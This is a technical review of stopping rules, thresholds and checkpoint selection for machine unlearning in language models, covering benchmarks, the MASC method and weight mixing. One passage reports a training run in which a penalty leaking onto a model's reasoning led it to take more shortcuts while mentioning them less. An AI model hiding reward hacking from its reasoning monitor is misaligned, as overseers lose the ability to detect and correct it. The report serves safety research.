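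A change of language or script can have the same effect as a change of wording. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), after unlearning in English, a model passed TOFU's forgetting test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed when the same questions were written in Hindi's own script. After unlearning in Hindi, it passed in Hindi but not consistently in the other languages.

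*Learning What to Forget* (2026) scores each forgotten fact by the worst case. The tester asks the question in several wordings, with and without related questions and answers from the retain set in front, and keeps the score from the attempt that recovers the most of the fact. The paper uses the average score for the retain set, because a reworded question can produce an equally valid answer in different words, which a worst-case score would wrongly count as damage.

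### Fixed limits that the reference fails

Yang and Yeung first judged their candidates by limits they had set in advance. A candidate had to show no significant leftover knowledge under new phrasings, have an NLL of at most 0.5 on the kept facts, and pass a recovery test. For the recovery test, they retaught the candidate the forgotten facts, then measured the KL divergence between its probabilities and those of the model before unlearning, on the kept facts and on Wikipedia text. The divergence could be at most 0.5. The idea is that relearning should return the model to its starting point if the removal was clean, whereas collateral damage should remain.

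Only 3 of the 820 candidates passed every test. Yang and Yeung then ran the same tests on the retrained references, and 44 of the 45 failed, so a perfect unlearning method would have failed almost every time. Most references passed the check for leftover knowledge, but only 11 met the limit on the kept facts and only 7 passed the recovery test.

The limits were too strict for the model to meet reliably even before unlearning. It had just learned the facts to be kept, but its median NLL on them was 1.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 30%. The limit of 0.5 required a probability of about 61%, and the model met it in only 4 of 45 cases before unlearning.

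The recovery test had a different fault. Any further training changes a model, so even the model before unlearning moved away from its starting point when it was trained on the forgotten facts again. Its median distance was 0.92, and it failed the test in 31 of 45 cases. The distance generally grew with the number of relearning steps. Three of the five model families stayed below 0.5 with 15 steps, but with the usual 75 or so, the result partly depended on the length of the test. OLMo-2 moved by at least 1.4 at every length, so a shorter test wouldn't have helped there.

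A developer without a retrained reference can still catch a limit on damage that is too strict by checking it against the model from before unlearning, which is always available. If that model can't meet the limit, the limit is too strict for any model derived from it.

### How much two retrainings differ

Taking the limits from a retrained reference avoids this problem, but retraining again would give slightly different limits. Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining three times for one combination in each of the five model families and compared the results fact by fact. They used the 90th percentile of the gaps as the retraining noise, which ranged from 0.82 to 2.92 nats across families, with a median of 0.93. Two equally valid references can therefore differ in the probability of a fact by a factor of about 2.5 in a typical family and 18 in the noisiest.

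This noise limits how tight a threshold can be. If a developer accepts only models within 0.3 nats of the reference on every fact, a second retraining would often fail too, even though retraining is what the developer was trying to imitate. The estimates are rough because they rest on three retrainings per family.

Yang and Yeung then replaced the fixed limits with new ones based on the retraining noise, the reference and the model before unlearning. With these limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 of the 45 combinations. But 29 of the 38 came from the Qwen family, where retraining was noisiest and the tolerance therefore widest. When they applied the smallest tolerance, 0.82 nats, to every family, only 4 candidates passed. Noisy retraining makes it easier to call a model successfully unlearned, so a pass means little unless the tolerance is reported with it.

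In the 15 combinations where at least one candidate passed, the candidates chosen under the new limits were on average 0.80 nats from the reference on new phrasings. The candidates that best matched the reference on the training phrasings were 5.17 nats away on the new ones, a factor of about 176 in probability. Yang and Yeung caution that this is not a fair comparison, because the new limits explicitly require a small distance on new phrasings. The 5.17 nats still measures how far from the goal a developer would have been after relying on the training phrasings.

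Unlearning adds noise, which can grow as unlearning continues. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports that, for Qwen2.5-1.5B with four seeds, the confidence intervals for the log-likelihood of the forgotten text were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened. Models with different training histories also diverged during unlearning, at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$. A tolerance estimated early in a run may therefore be too tight later. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) recommends training the original model several times as well as repeating the unlearning, because using a single original model hides part of the variation.

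### Comparing with facts the model never learned

Facts of the same type that no model has ever seen offer a cheaper yardstick than retraining. For each forgotten fact $F_i$ and each comparison fact $P_j$, Yang and Yeung calculated how much the NLL had changed from the base model $M_0$ to the candidate $C$:

$$\Delta_i^F = \mathrm{NLL}_C(F_i) - \mathrm{NLL}_{M_0}(F_i), \qquad \Delta_j^P = \mathrm{NLL}_C(P_j) - \mathrm{NLL}_{M_0}(P_j).$$

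Subtracting the base model's NLL adjusts for some answers being harder to guess than others. General damage to the candidate should raise both sets of differences, so it shouldn't be mistaken for forgetting. If the candidate has forgotten the facts, the two sets should be similar. Significantly lower values for the forgotten facts mean that some knowledge remains. To test this, Yang and Yeung ranked all the differences together and checked whether those for the forgotten facts ranked unusually low (a one-sided Mann–Whitney test).

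With too few facts, this test can never reject anything. Suppose there are four forgotten facts and four comparison facts. The strongest sign of leftover knowledge would be the forgotten facts taking the four lowest of the eight places. If the two groups didn't differ, each of the $\binom{8}{4} = 70$ arrangements would be equally likely, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/70, or about 0.014. But someone who tests 20 candidates and wants at most a 5% chance of any false rejection needs a p-value of at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$ to reject even the clearest case, so a model that had forgotten nothing would still pass.

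In general, with $m$ forgotten facts, $n$ comparison facts, $K$ candidates and an error rate of $\alpha$, a rejection is possible only if

$$\binom{m+n}{m} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha}.$$

For 20 candidates at 5%, the right-hand side is 400, far more than the 70 that four comparison facts give on the left. Eight comparison facts would have been enough, since $\binom{12}{4} = 495$, and sixteen give $\binom{20}{4} = 4{,}845$. In the experiment, the test excluded none of the 820 candidates when it used four comparison facts and 498 when it used sixteen.

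Adding comparison facts takes almost no compute because the model only has to score them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change the training. The bound also limits the number of candidates, allowing at most three when there are four facts on each side. A developer who tests 20 checkpoints from a single run needs as many comparison facts as one who tests 20 methods. Meeting the bound only makes a rejection possible, and small amounts of leftover knowledge may still go unnoticed.

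Yang and Yeung also checked the test on models whose condition they knew, using another held-out set of phrasings. The test rejected the model before unlearning in all 45 combinations and accepted the retrained reference in 44 of them.

A model can pass the test and still be a poor match for the reference. The test detects only too little forgetting, so a model that has forgotten far too much can pass. Among the 322 candidates that passed, the median gap between the forgotten and comparison facts was 1.93 nats, and only 28% were demonstrably within 0.93 nats. A target needs both an upper and a lower limit, and unseen facts can be used to set them.

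Even a model at exactly the right level may have forgotten nothing. Yang and Yeung took the model before unlearning and subtracted 10 from the logits of the forgotten answers' tokens, leaving the knowledge intact. The resulting model passed the one-sided test in 28 of the 45 combinations. In 12 of them, the fixed penalty happened to put the NLL close enough to the reference's to pass every test based on the model's outputs alone, including the two-sided one. Yang and Yeung expect relearning to reveal immediately that such a model still has the knowledge.

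### When the right level can be found without retraining

Yang and Yeung's theorem concerns a developer who must choose among candidates without seeing the retrained reference. The developer knows each candidate's NLL on the forgotten facts, each candidate's result in the recovery test, and the distribution of NLLs that the model before unlearning gives to never-learned facts. Call all this information $X$, and let $\tau^\star$ be the reference's NLL on the forgotten facts. A candidate is adequate if it is close to the reference overall and its NLL on the forgotten facts is at least $\tau^\star$. Under two assumptions, a rule that always picks an adequate candidate exists if and only if

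$$\tau^\star = g(X)$$

for some function $g$, in other words if the known information determines the threshold.

One direction of the proof is constructive. If the developer can calculate $\tau^\star$, they discard every candidate below it and choose the remaining one with the best recovery result, which the first assumption says is close to the reference. For the other direction, suppose two situations look identical to the developer but have different thresholds. A developer following any rule picks the same candidate in both, and the second assumption is that no candidate is adequate in both, so every rule fails in at least one. The proof depends heavily on these assumptions, which Yang and Yeung call strong. For example, the second would fail if the tolerance for closeness were wide enough for one candidate to be adequate in both situations.

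The threshold $\tau^\star$ is simple to find if the reference treats the forgotten facts just like facts that were never taught. It is then the average NLL of the never-taught facts. This assumption is plausible for random invented facts, but it fails when the retained data help a model work out the answer.

Answers in the TOFU benchmark follow a common style, so a model trained on the other authors can predict much of an answer about an author it wasn't trained on. Yang and Yeung tested unlearning of twenty authors in Phi-1.5. The retrained reference had a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of only about 0.5 to 2 on the forgotten answers, while new questions and answers that no model had seen scored around 8. The comparison test rejected all 16 candidates with each of three seeds. A developer who kept training until the forgotten answers reached 8 would end at least 6 nats above the reference,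 making the answers at least 400 times less likely than they are under the reference. Comparison questions that copied TOFU's style more closely might narrow the gap, since the model could predict more of their wording too.

Developers can check in advance which situation they are in by estimating the difference in NLL on the forgotten facts between the reference and the model before unlearning. The difference is large when the facts could have been learned only from the forget set, and close to zero when they can be inferred from the retained data. To estimate it without a reference, Yang and Yeung measured the NLL with the supporting evidence for each fact in the base model's prompt. In a controlled series with five degrees of inferability and five seeds, the estimates ranked the cases almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.97). But the average error was 1.7 nats, more than the retraining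 noise in most families, so developers can use the estimate to judge whether the never-learned level is usable, but not to replace the threshold.

Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026), in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, prove a related limit for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. Take a simple learner that stores the smallest positive example it has seen. The datasets {3, 4, 10} and {3, 9, 10} both produce the model "3". Retraining without the 3 gives 4 on the first dataset and 9 on the second, but the unlearning method receives the same input in both cases, so it can't return the right answer for both. Language models are far more complex than the paper's examples and store much more about their data, but plain gradient ascent on the forget set is a method of this kind, so its correct end point may depend on data it never uses.

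### A target metric that falls for the wrong reason

Outside unlearning, there is no retrained model to compare against, and a developer may have little to go on except the target metric. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which such a metric was misleading. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning a high score without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

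Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), analyses a small run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. If the target metric had been open discussion of shortcuts, the run would have looked like a clear success. But features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

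When Google hid the reasoning in a comparable run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. The quoted figures compare only the beginning and end of training, so they are evidence that the metric is misleading, but not that the transition was abrupt.

As with the training phrasings, training acted directly on the text that the metric measured. A developer using a threshold of half the original mentions would have approved a model that took more shortcuts than before. To notice this, they would have had to inspect the solutions as well as the reasoning.

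## Stopping rules compared

Suppose a developer is removing a set of facts from a model and saves a checkpoint every 20 steps. The target metric is the share of questions about those facts that the model still answers correctly, and utility is its score on what it should keep. Here is an invented run in which removal and damage both come abruptly:

| Step | Target metric | Utility |
|---|---|---|
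| 0 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.93 | 0.62 |
| 40 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| 80 | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

A developer who accepts a utility loss of at most 5% needs a utility score of at least 0.589. The last checkpoint to reach it is step 40, where the model still answers 90% of the questions, so training has removed almost nothing. With a 10% limit, the minimum drops to 0.558 and step 60 qualifies, with about two-thirds of the correct answers gone. A developer who waits for the target metric to fall to 0.10 stops at step 80 and loses a third of the utility. One who plans 100 steps and keeps the final model loses more than four-fifths.

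These rules give different stopping points only because utility starts to fall before the removal is complete. If utility had stayed at 0.62 until step 80, both utility limits and the target threshold would have given step 80. As it is, no checkpoint meets both the 0.10 target threshold and the 10% utility limit.

Most rules for unlearning belong to one of four families, though some combine them:

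| Rule | What it needs | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | A number of steps or epochs | Training only | The same budget barely affects one model and ruins another |
| Forget-side threshold | Forget examples and a target level | A short test at each check, but the run can end early | Damage elsewhere goes unmeasured |
| Retain-side limit | Retained examples and a baseline score | A test of retained abilities at each check | The run ends while the behaviour remains |
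| Selection among checkpoints | Both measurements, and often a reference level | A full run, storage, and an evaluation of every checkpoint | A collapsed model ranks first, or no saved checkpoint is good enough |

### A budget fixed in advance

A fixed budget needs no measurements during training, and anyone can reproduce it. It works best when the training can't do much harm. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026) locates the parts of a model that support a dangerous capability and edits them directly. It then runs exactly 100 training steps, which by default can change only 1% of the weights in those parts.

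With ordinary unlearning, the right budget for one model can be wrong for the next. Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, trained two models to forget Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers about him. They report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the NLL. A model that guesses evenly among 100 tokens has a perplexity of 100. These are their results for gradient ascent at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$:

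| Epochs | Qwen3-8B, forgotten answers | Qwen3-8B, utility text | Llama-3-8B, forgotten answers | Llama-3-8B, utility text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.9 | $4.8 \times 10^{10}$ | 57.6 |
| 3 | 4.8 | 7.4 | $4.5 \times 10^{18}$ | 187 |

Three epochs of the same method at the same learning rate leave most of Qwen's knowledge about Musk intact but wreck Llama. Llama has no good stopping point at the end of any epoch, because it has forgotten little after one, and after two the perplexity of the forgotten answers is in the tens of billions.

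### A threshold on the forget set

A forget-side threshold ends the run when the target metric first reaches a chosen level. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version for language models in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*. They ran gradient ascent on a sequence of text and tracked two scores, memorisation accuracy and extraction likelihood. *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* (2025) describes these as tests of whether a sequence counts as forgotten. Memorisation accuracy is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly given the real preceding text. Extraction likelihood measures how much the model's continuations from different points in the sequence overlap with the real ones.

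The threshold for each score is its average on text the model has never trained on. The sequence counts as forgotten once both scores are no higher than these averages, so the run ends well before the scores reach zero. Yang and Yeung's comparison with never-learned facts uses the same idea. Jang and colleagues saw little or no loss of general performance, according to the 2025 survey, but their threshold doesn't test for such a loss. In a run like the invented one, a rule that checks only forgetting would pass a model that had lost a third of its utility.

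A threshold can also control how much of the model to train. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) start by training only the few layers where the forget-set gradient is largest relative to the retain-set gradient. After a round of training, they score how closely the model's continuations match the text it should forget, from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold (they give 0.05 as an example), they add the next layer in the ranking and train again.

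A threshold of 0.05 is probably too strict for some data, since MUSE's retrained reference model for the news articles scores about 0.2 on the same kind of measure. Ranjan and colleagues' models, trained with gradient ascent on TOFU questions, finished at about 0.30, so the threshold can't have ended those runs. Their rule also stops training when the metric levels off or the run reaches a maximum number of epochs, and presumably one of these conditions ended the runs. In practice, a threshold rule may therefore just stop training after a fixed number of epochs.

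A model that scores perfectly on the forget set can regain the removed behaviour when its weights are rounded. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) reports a test of SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the text. After unlearning the Harry Potter books, the model scored 0.0 out of 100 for reciting them, which would satisfy any threshold. Rounding its weights to 4 bits raised the score to 71.3. A developer who plans to release a rounded version should apply the threshold to that version.

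### MASC, a loss with its own stopping rule

Di Gennaro and colleagues' method, MASC (Margin Self-Correction), uses the same condition for its loss and its stopping rule. At each position in a forgotten text, the program gives the model the true preceding text and compares the logit of the true next token, $z_y$, with the logits of its $k$ strongest competitors. The result is the restricted margin:

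$$m = \beta z_y - \log \sum_{v \in S_k} e^{\beta z_v}.$$

$S_k$ is the set of competitors, and a larger $\beta$ gives the strongest of them more influence. With $\beta = 1$, $\sigma(m)$ is the probability the true token would have if the model could choose only among it and the $k$ competitors. The developer sets a limit $\rho$ on this restricted probability. A position violates the limit when

$$m > \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

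When $\rho = 0.5$, the right-hand side is zero, so a violation means the true token is more probable than all $k$ competitors combined.

The loss penalises violations in proportion to their size. It also penalises positions that are only just within the limit. It stops penalising a token once the margin is safely low, whereas gradient ascent would keep lowering it. A second term penalises drift from the original model on the retain set.

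To decide when to stop, the program samples 8 to 16 forget examples that are not in the current training batch. It calculates the share of violating positions in each example and averages these shares to get the violation rate. The run ends at the first check where this rate is at or below a tolerance $\alpha$. The check is quick because the model scores only a few texts.

The tolerance also limits the chance of exact reproduction. Suppose a forgotten answer has $T$ tokens, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them violate the limit, and $\beta = 1$. Each of the other tokens has a restricted probability of at most $\rho$. Its ordinary probability can't be higher, because the full vocabulary only adds competitors. The violating tokens have a probability of at most 1, so

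$$P(a \mid q) \le \rho^{\lceil (1-\alpha)T \rceil}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 tokens, at least 18 tokens meet the limit, so the bound is $0.5^{18}$, or about 4 in a million.

The guarantee is weaker in practice. Di Gennaro and colleagues used those values of $\rho$ and $\alpha$ only for the Harry Potter books. On TOFU they set $\rho$ to 0.70 and $\alpha$ to 0.475, which gives a bound of $0.7^{11}$, or about 2%, for a 20-token answer. The bound also requires each text to meet the condition, but the stopping rule checks only the average over a sample. If nine sampled texts have no violations and the tenth violates the limit at every position, the average is 0.1 and the run can stop, even though the bound gives no useful limit for the tenth. Di Gennaro and colleagues also note that the bound doesn't cover the same knowledge expressed in different words.

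#### Speed and results

MASC took 88 seconds on one H100 processor to make Llama-2-7B forget twenty TOFU authors, while six other methods took between 305 and 983 seconds with their published training schedules. MASC is faster partly because it uses LoRA, and it took 141 seconds when it trained all the weights instead. These times cover only the final run, not any search for $\rho$, $\alpha$ and the other settings, which differ across the three benchmarks.

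The model's TOFU utility after MASC was 0.67, compared with 0.63 before unlearning and 0.61 for the retrained reference. Its answers about the forgotten authors had a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.37 with the correct answers, close to the reference's 0.40. But it gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.33, more than twice the reference's 0.15, and it failed the statistical test for a match with the reference. The other methods failed by a much wider margin.

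Across five seeds, the rule stopped these runs at step 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5 steps. The overlap score varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.14, so runs that stopped at nearly the same step had forgotten quite different amounts.

On MUSE, the outcome depended heavily on the data. All the scores below run from 0 to 100:

| Data and model | Reciting the forget set | Knowledge of the forget set | Knowledge of the retain set | Time (seconds) |
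|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, original | 57.25 | 66.45 | 54.90 | |
| News, retrained reference | 20.26 | 32.55 | 55.31 | |
| News, NPO with drift penalty | 6.32 | 51.78 | 44.36 | 4,063 |
| News, GradDiff | 0.26 | 25.30 | 34.38 | 2,518 |
| News, MASC | 1.10 | 19.37 | 23.14 | 139 |
| Books, original | 99.70 | 47.12 | 69.13 | |
| Books, retrained reference | 14.45 | 30.29 | 68.74 | |
| Books, NPO with drift penalty | 0.00 | 23.34 | 67.74 | 2,570 |
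| Books, MASC | 0.90 | 30.90 | 65.30 | 65 |

In the test on books, MASC nearly matched the reference's knowledge of the forgotten text and kept most of its knowledge of the retained text. On the news articles, it met its stopping rule, but knowledge of the retained articles fell from 54.90 to 23.14. Di Gennaro and colleagues describe its retained utility there as "sometimes slightly lower", which understates a loss of more than half. The loss function penalises drift on the retain set, but the stopping rule does not use that set, so it could not end the run when the damage appeared.

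A test of how easily an outsider can detect the forgotten text suggests that the rule stopped too early on the books and too late on the news. The original models score −57 for books and −100 for news, while the retrained reference models score close to zero. MASC finished at −49 on the books, hardly better than the original, and at +42 on the news, well past the reference.

The number of competitors also affects when the run stops. Adding competitors increases the sum in the margin even if the true token's logit hasn't changed, so the condition is easier to meet. On TOFU, raising $k$ from 10 to 1,000 moved the stop from step 82 to step 74, and the overlap with the forgotten answers rose from 0.30 to 0.64, while utility hardly changed.

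MASC's stopping rule doesn't seem to transfer to other losses. Di Gennaro and colleagues tracked the violation rate while GradDiff and SimNPO processed the same number of forget tokens as MASC. The rate fell steadily under MASC but stayed close to its starting value under the other two, so the rule would not have stopped them. The rate might fall with longer training, since both methods normally train for much longer than MASC. Even so, a developer can't add the rule to an existing method and expect it to end the run at a sensible point.

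### A limit on damage

A retain-side limit ends the run once the model has lost a chosen amount of what it should keep. The original model already provides the baseline. When this rule fails, it usually stops the run too early, as at step 40 in the invented run, and a developer who looks only at utility won't notice.

The developer also has to decide whether to keep the last checkpoint within the limit or the first one past it, which can exceed the limit by any amount. MUSE keeps the first one past it, which is why gradient ascent scored 0.0 on the retained articles. In the invented run, this choice would select step 60 instead of step 40 under the 5% limit, and step 80 instead of step 60 under the 10% limit.

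In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski and colleagues (2023) studied agents that train on a proxy reward, while the designer cares about a true reward that training doesn't measure. The true reward often rises with the proxy at first, then falls as the agent keeps improving on the proxy. They derived an early-stopping rule that is guaranteed to prevent this fall.

In their setting, an agent's behaviour is a list of how often it takes each action in each situation, and both rewards are weighted sums of these frequencies. Each reward therefore corresponds to a direction in which behaviour can change. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the two rewards and $\varphi$ the angle between a training step and the proxy. The angle between the step and the true reward is then at most $\theta + \varphi$, so the true reward is certain to rise while

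$$\theta + \varphi < 90^\circ.$$

Early in training, the agent can move almost straight towards a higher proxy reward. Later it reaches limits on what behaviour is possible, and the angle $\varphi$ between its steps and the proxy's direction grows. The rule stops training when $\varphi$ reaches $90^\circ - \theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two rewards. If $\theta$ is 30°, for example, training stops when $\varphi$ reaches 60°.

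The guarantee assumes that the designer knows an upper limit on the angle $\theta$. If the assumed limit is too low, the true reward may fall before training stops. If it is too high, training stops earlier than necessary. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, the rule prevented the decline in every case but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. A developer who is removing a behaviour from a language model has no obvious way to work out such an angle, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The experiments still show that ruling out any overshoot can mean losing a substantial share of the reward.

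### Choosing among saved checkpoints

A developer can also let the run finish and choose a checkpoint afterwards. The developer can then compare checkpoints on both removal and damage, but must complete the whole run and evaluate every candidate. Each checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model also takes about 14 gigabytes of storage at two bytes per weight, though with LoRA the developer needs to save only the small added matrices.

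Kurmanji and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, used this approach to correct overshoot in image classifiers. Their unlearning method, SCRUB, raises the error on the forget set, sometimes too far. In the version with rewinding, they save a checkpoint after every epoch and, when training ends, measure the final model's error on held-out examples of the same sort as the forget set. The model never trained on these examples, so this error approximates the forget-set error of a model retrained without the forget set. They then return to the checkpoint whose forget-set error is closest to that level. Rewinding greatly improved protection against attempts to identify the forgotten examples.

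If similar but never-learned facts had a target metric of 0.25 in the invented run, rewinding would select step 60, where the metric is 0.30. This works only if the reference level comes from a model that still performs well. Kurmanji and colleagues measure it on the last checkpoint, which in the invented run has lost most of its utility. That model would probably fail held-out questions that the original could have guessed, so the reference level would drop towards zero and the rule would select step 80 or 100. Measuring the reference level on the original model would avoid this.

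#### Excluding collapsed models first

A ranking by forgetting alone tends to put collapsed models first, so Maharjan and Liu reject some checkpoints before ranking the rest. They reject any that still produce Musk's name in answer to direct questions. They also reject collapsed models, identified by signs such as repeated punctuation and by a utility perplexity above 100. They then choose the remaining checkpoint with the highest perplexity on the forgotten answers.

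The perplexity limit of 100 is very loose. The original Llama model had a utility perplexity of 4.7, so at the limit a typical token has only about a twentieth of its earlier probability. The Llama checkpoint selected for gradient ascent, taken after two epochs, passed with 57.6. Its perplexity on the retain set, which includes questions about people similar to Musk, was 3.1 million, far worse than the roughly 128,000 that uniform guessing over Llama 3's vocabulary would give. It correctly answered 48% of the indirect questions about those people, all of which the original model had answered correctly.

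The limit also misses cases that Maharjan and Liu regard as collapse, such as the third epoch of gradient ascent with a drift penalty. At the learning rates they chose for that method, the third-epoch checkpoints had utility perplexities of 13.7 for Qwen and 63.7 for Llama. Both also had a higher perplexity on the forgotten answers than the second-epoch checkpoints that Maharjan and Liu selected. The third epoch would have ranked above the second on these figures alone, so they presumably excluded it after inspecting the models' output.

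A loose limit does more harm when the checkpoints that pass it are ranked by how much they forgot, because the top-ranked checkpoint is often among the most aggressive of them. A tighter limit on the retain set itself would have excluded the Llama model, but it wouldn't have fixed the measurement of forgetting, which used direct questions. On indirect questions, the chosen Qwen models still named Musk in their reasoning about nine times out of ten.

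#### Ninety per cent of the maximum

Das and Roy instead require a certain amount of forgetting, then rank settings by utility. They used WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They varied how many weights their method could edit, how many directions it removed from the model's internal representations, and how strongly it removed them. For each model and subject, they found the largest drop in accuracy that any setting produced, then kept the setting with the best utility among those that achieved at least 90% of that drop. They chose it on separate data and opened the final test set only afterwards, so the choice didn't inflate their reported results.

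The rule makes sense when the last bit of removal loses the most utility. In one sweep with Qwen3-8B, editing 1% of the weights lowered the average WMDP accuracy from 62.1% to 41.2% and kept 96.1% of the utility. Editing 5% lowered the accuracy only to 38.8% and kept 91.8% of the utility. But the 1% setting would narrowly fail the rule here, because its drop is 20.9 percentage points and 90% of the largest drop is just under 21.0. Das and Roy applied the rule to other data, so this may not have affected their choice.

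The rule was used to choose among settings, with the final training fixed at 100 steps, but it works the same way for checkpoints. In the invented run, the largest drop in the target metric is 0.93, at step 100, so a checkpoint needs a drop of at least 0.837 (90% of 0.93). Only steps 80 and 100 qualify, and the rule selects step 80 because it has the higher utility. Step 80 still loses a third of the utility, but the rule sets no limit on damage.

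The checkpoint that the 90% rule selects also depends on the most extreme checkpoint in the comparison. If the developer first discards every checkpoint with a utility below 0.5, this removes steps 80 and 100, the largest remaining drop is 0.65, and the rule selects step 60. If the cut-off for collapse is 0.3 instead, this removes only step 100, and the rule still selects step 80. A developer who combines the two rules should therefore choose the cut-off for collapse as carefully as the 90% threshold.

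### Adjusting the dose after training

Every rule so far chooses among models that the training run happened to produce. A developer can create others by mixing the original weights, $\theta_0$, with the unlearned ones, $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_\mu = (1-\mu)\,\theta_0 + \mu\,\theta_1, \qquad 0 \le \mu \le 1.$$

Each weight in the new model is an average of its values in the original and unlearned models, weighted by $\mu$. Setting $\mu = 0$ gives the original model and $\mu = 1$ gives the unlearned one, so $\mu$ acts as a dose that the developer can change in steps as small as they like. With LoRA, the developer only has to multiply the contribution of the added matrices by $\mu$. Mixing involves no further training, so hysteresis doesn't prevent the developer from restoring the original.

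*Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (Wang et al.) uses mixing to compare methods that cause different amounts of damage. It takes the largest $\mu$ at which the mixed model keeps a chosen share of the original model's score on the retain set, then checks how much of the forget set remains. Its score, extraction strength, is based on how much of an answer the model must be given to complete the rest word for word. If the model needs the first three tokens of a ten-token answer, the extraction strength is about 0.7.

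The experiments covered two models and four unlearning methods, with ten TOFU authors to forget. As $\mu$ increased, both scores changed smoothly and mostly in one direction. Changing the training settings gave much less control, and even an intensive search often failed to restore the retained knowledge to the target level. When the retain score falls steadily as $\mu$ increases, a developer can find the right value by repeatedly halving the interval, and seven evaluations are enough to locate it to within 0.01.

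Mixing can't make a crude intervention selective. These are the extraction strengths for Llama-2-7B after mixing:

| Method | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent with drift penalty | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| The same, with early stopping | 0.79 | 0.02 |

Gradient ascent brought the scores on both the retain set and the forget set close to zero. Mixing then recovered 94% of the retained knowledge, but also 91% of the forgotten knowledge. When training included the drift penalty, the forget-set score after mixing was only about 12% of the original, because that training had separated the two kinds of knowledge better.

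Mixing weights still requires a good stopping rule. When Wang and colleagues stopped the drift-penalty run earlier and then mixed the weights, the model kept more of the retain set and less of the forget set. The gain was smaller with twenty authors. With two authors, early stopping preserved all of the retain-set knowledge but left twice as much of the forget set, 0.10 compared with 0.05.

In the invented run, the developer could mix the weights from step 80 with the original weights and look for the largest $\mu$ that keeps utility at 0.558 or above. If the target metric is then at or below 0.10, the mixed model meets both requirements, which no saved checkpoint did. If not, the developer can return to step 60 and repeat the next 20 steps at a lower learning rate with more frequent checkpoints, or change the loss.

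## Thresholds, checking intervals and measurement error

After settling on a metric and a stopping rule, a developer still has to choose a threshold, how often to check the metric and how many prompts to test. How much each choice matters depends on how steeply the metric falls.

### Steep and gradual falls

Suppose the target metric is the share of test questions that the model still answers correctly, and it falls along a logistic curve that passes 0.5 at step 105:

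$$m(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{(t-105)/s}}.$$

The width $s$ sets how gradual the fall is. Going from 0.9 to 0.1 takes about $4.4s$ steps, which is 9 steps when $s = 2$ and 88 when $s = 20$. The metric reaches a threshold $\theta$ at step

$$t_\theta = 105 + s\,\ln\frac{1-\theta}{\theta},$$

so any two thresholds lie ten times as far apart in the gradual run as in the steep one. The stopping steps below assume a check every 25 steps.

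| Threshold | Steep run, crossing | Steep run, stop | Gradual run, crossing | Gradual run, stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 105 | 125 | 105 | 125 |
| 0.2 | 108 | 125 | 133 | 150 |
| 0.05 | 111 | 125 | 164 | 175 |
| 0.01 | 114 | 125 | 197 | 200 |

In the steep run, the checking interval affects the stopping point much more than the threshold does. With a check every 5 steps, the run stops between steps 105 and 115, depending on the threshold. With a check every 50 steps, it always stops at step 150, so thresholds of 0.5 and 0.01 give the developer the same model. In the gradual run, with a check every 5 steps, the stop can come anywhere from step 105 to step 200, depending on the threshold.

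The threshold matters again in the steep run if a check lands during the fall. If the developer checks every 25 steps but starts at step 10, one check comes at step 110, where the metric is 0.08. The run then stops at step 110 with a threshold of 0.5 or 0.2, and at step 135 with a threshold of 0.05 or 0.01.

*When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) reports a real jump of this kind, though in self-distillation, where a model learns from a copy of itself, rather than in behaviour removal. In one run, the average answer grew from about 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88. A rule that checked answer length at every step would have stopped at step 88 with any threshold between those two values. In the same study, a run counts as collapsed at the first evaluated step where test accuracy is below 0.01. But the shorter runs were tested only at the end, so their accuracy may have dipped below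 0.01 earlier without being detected.

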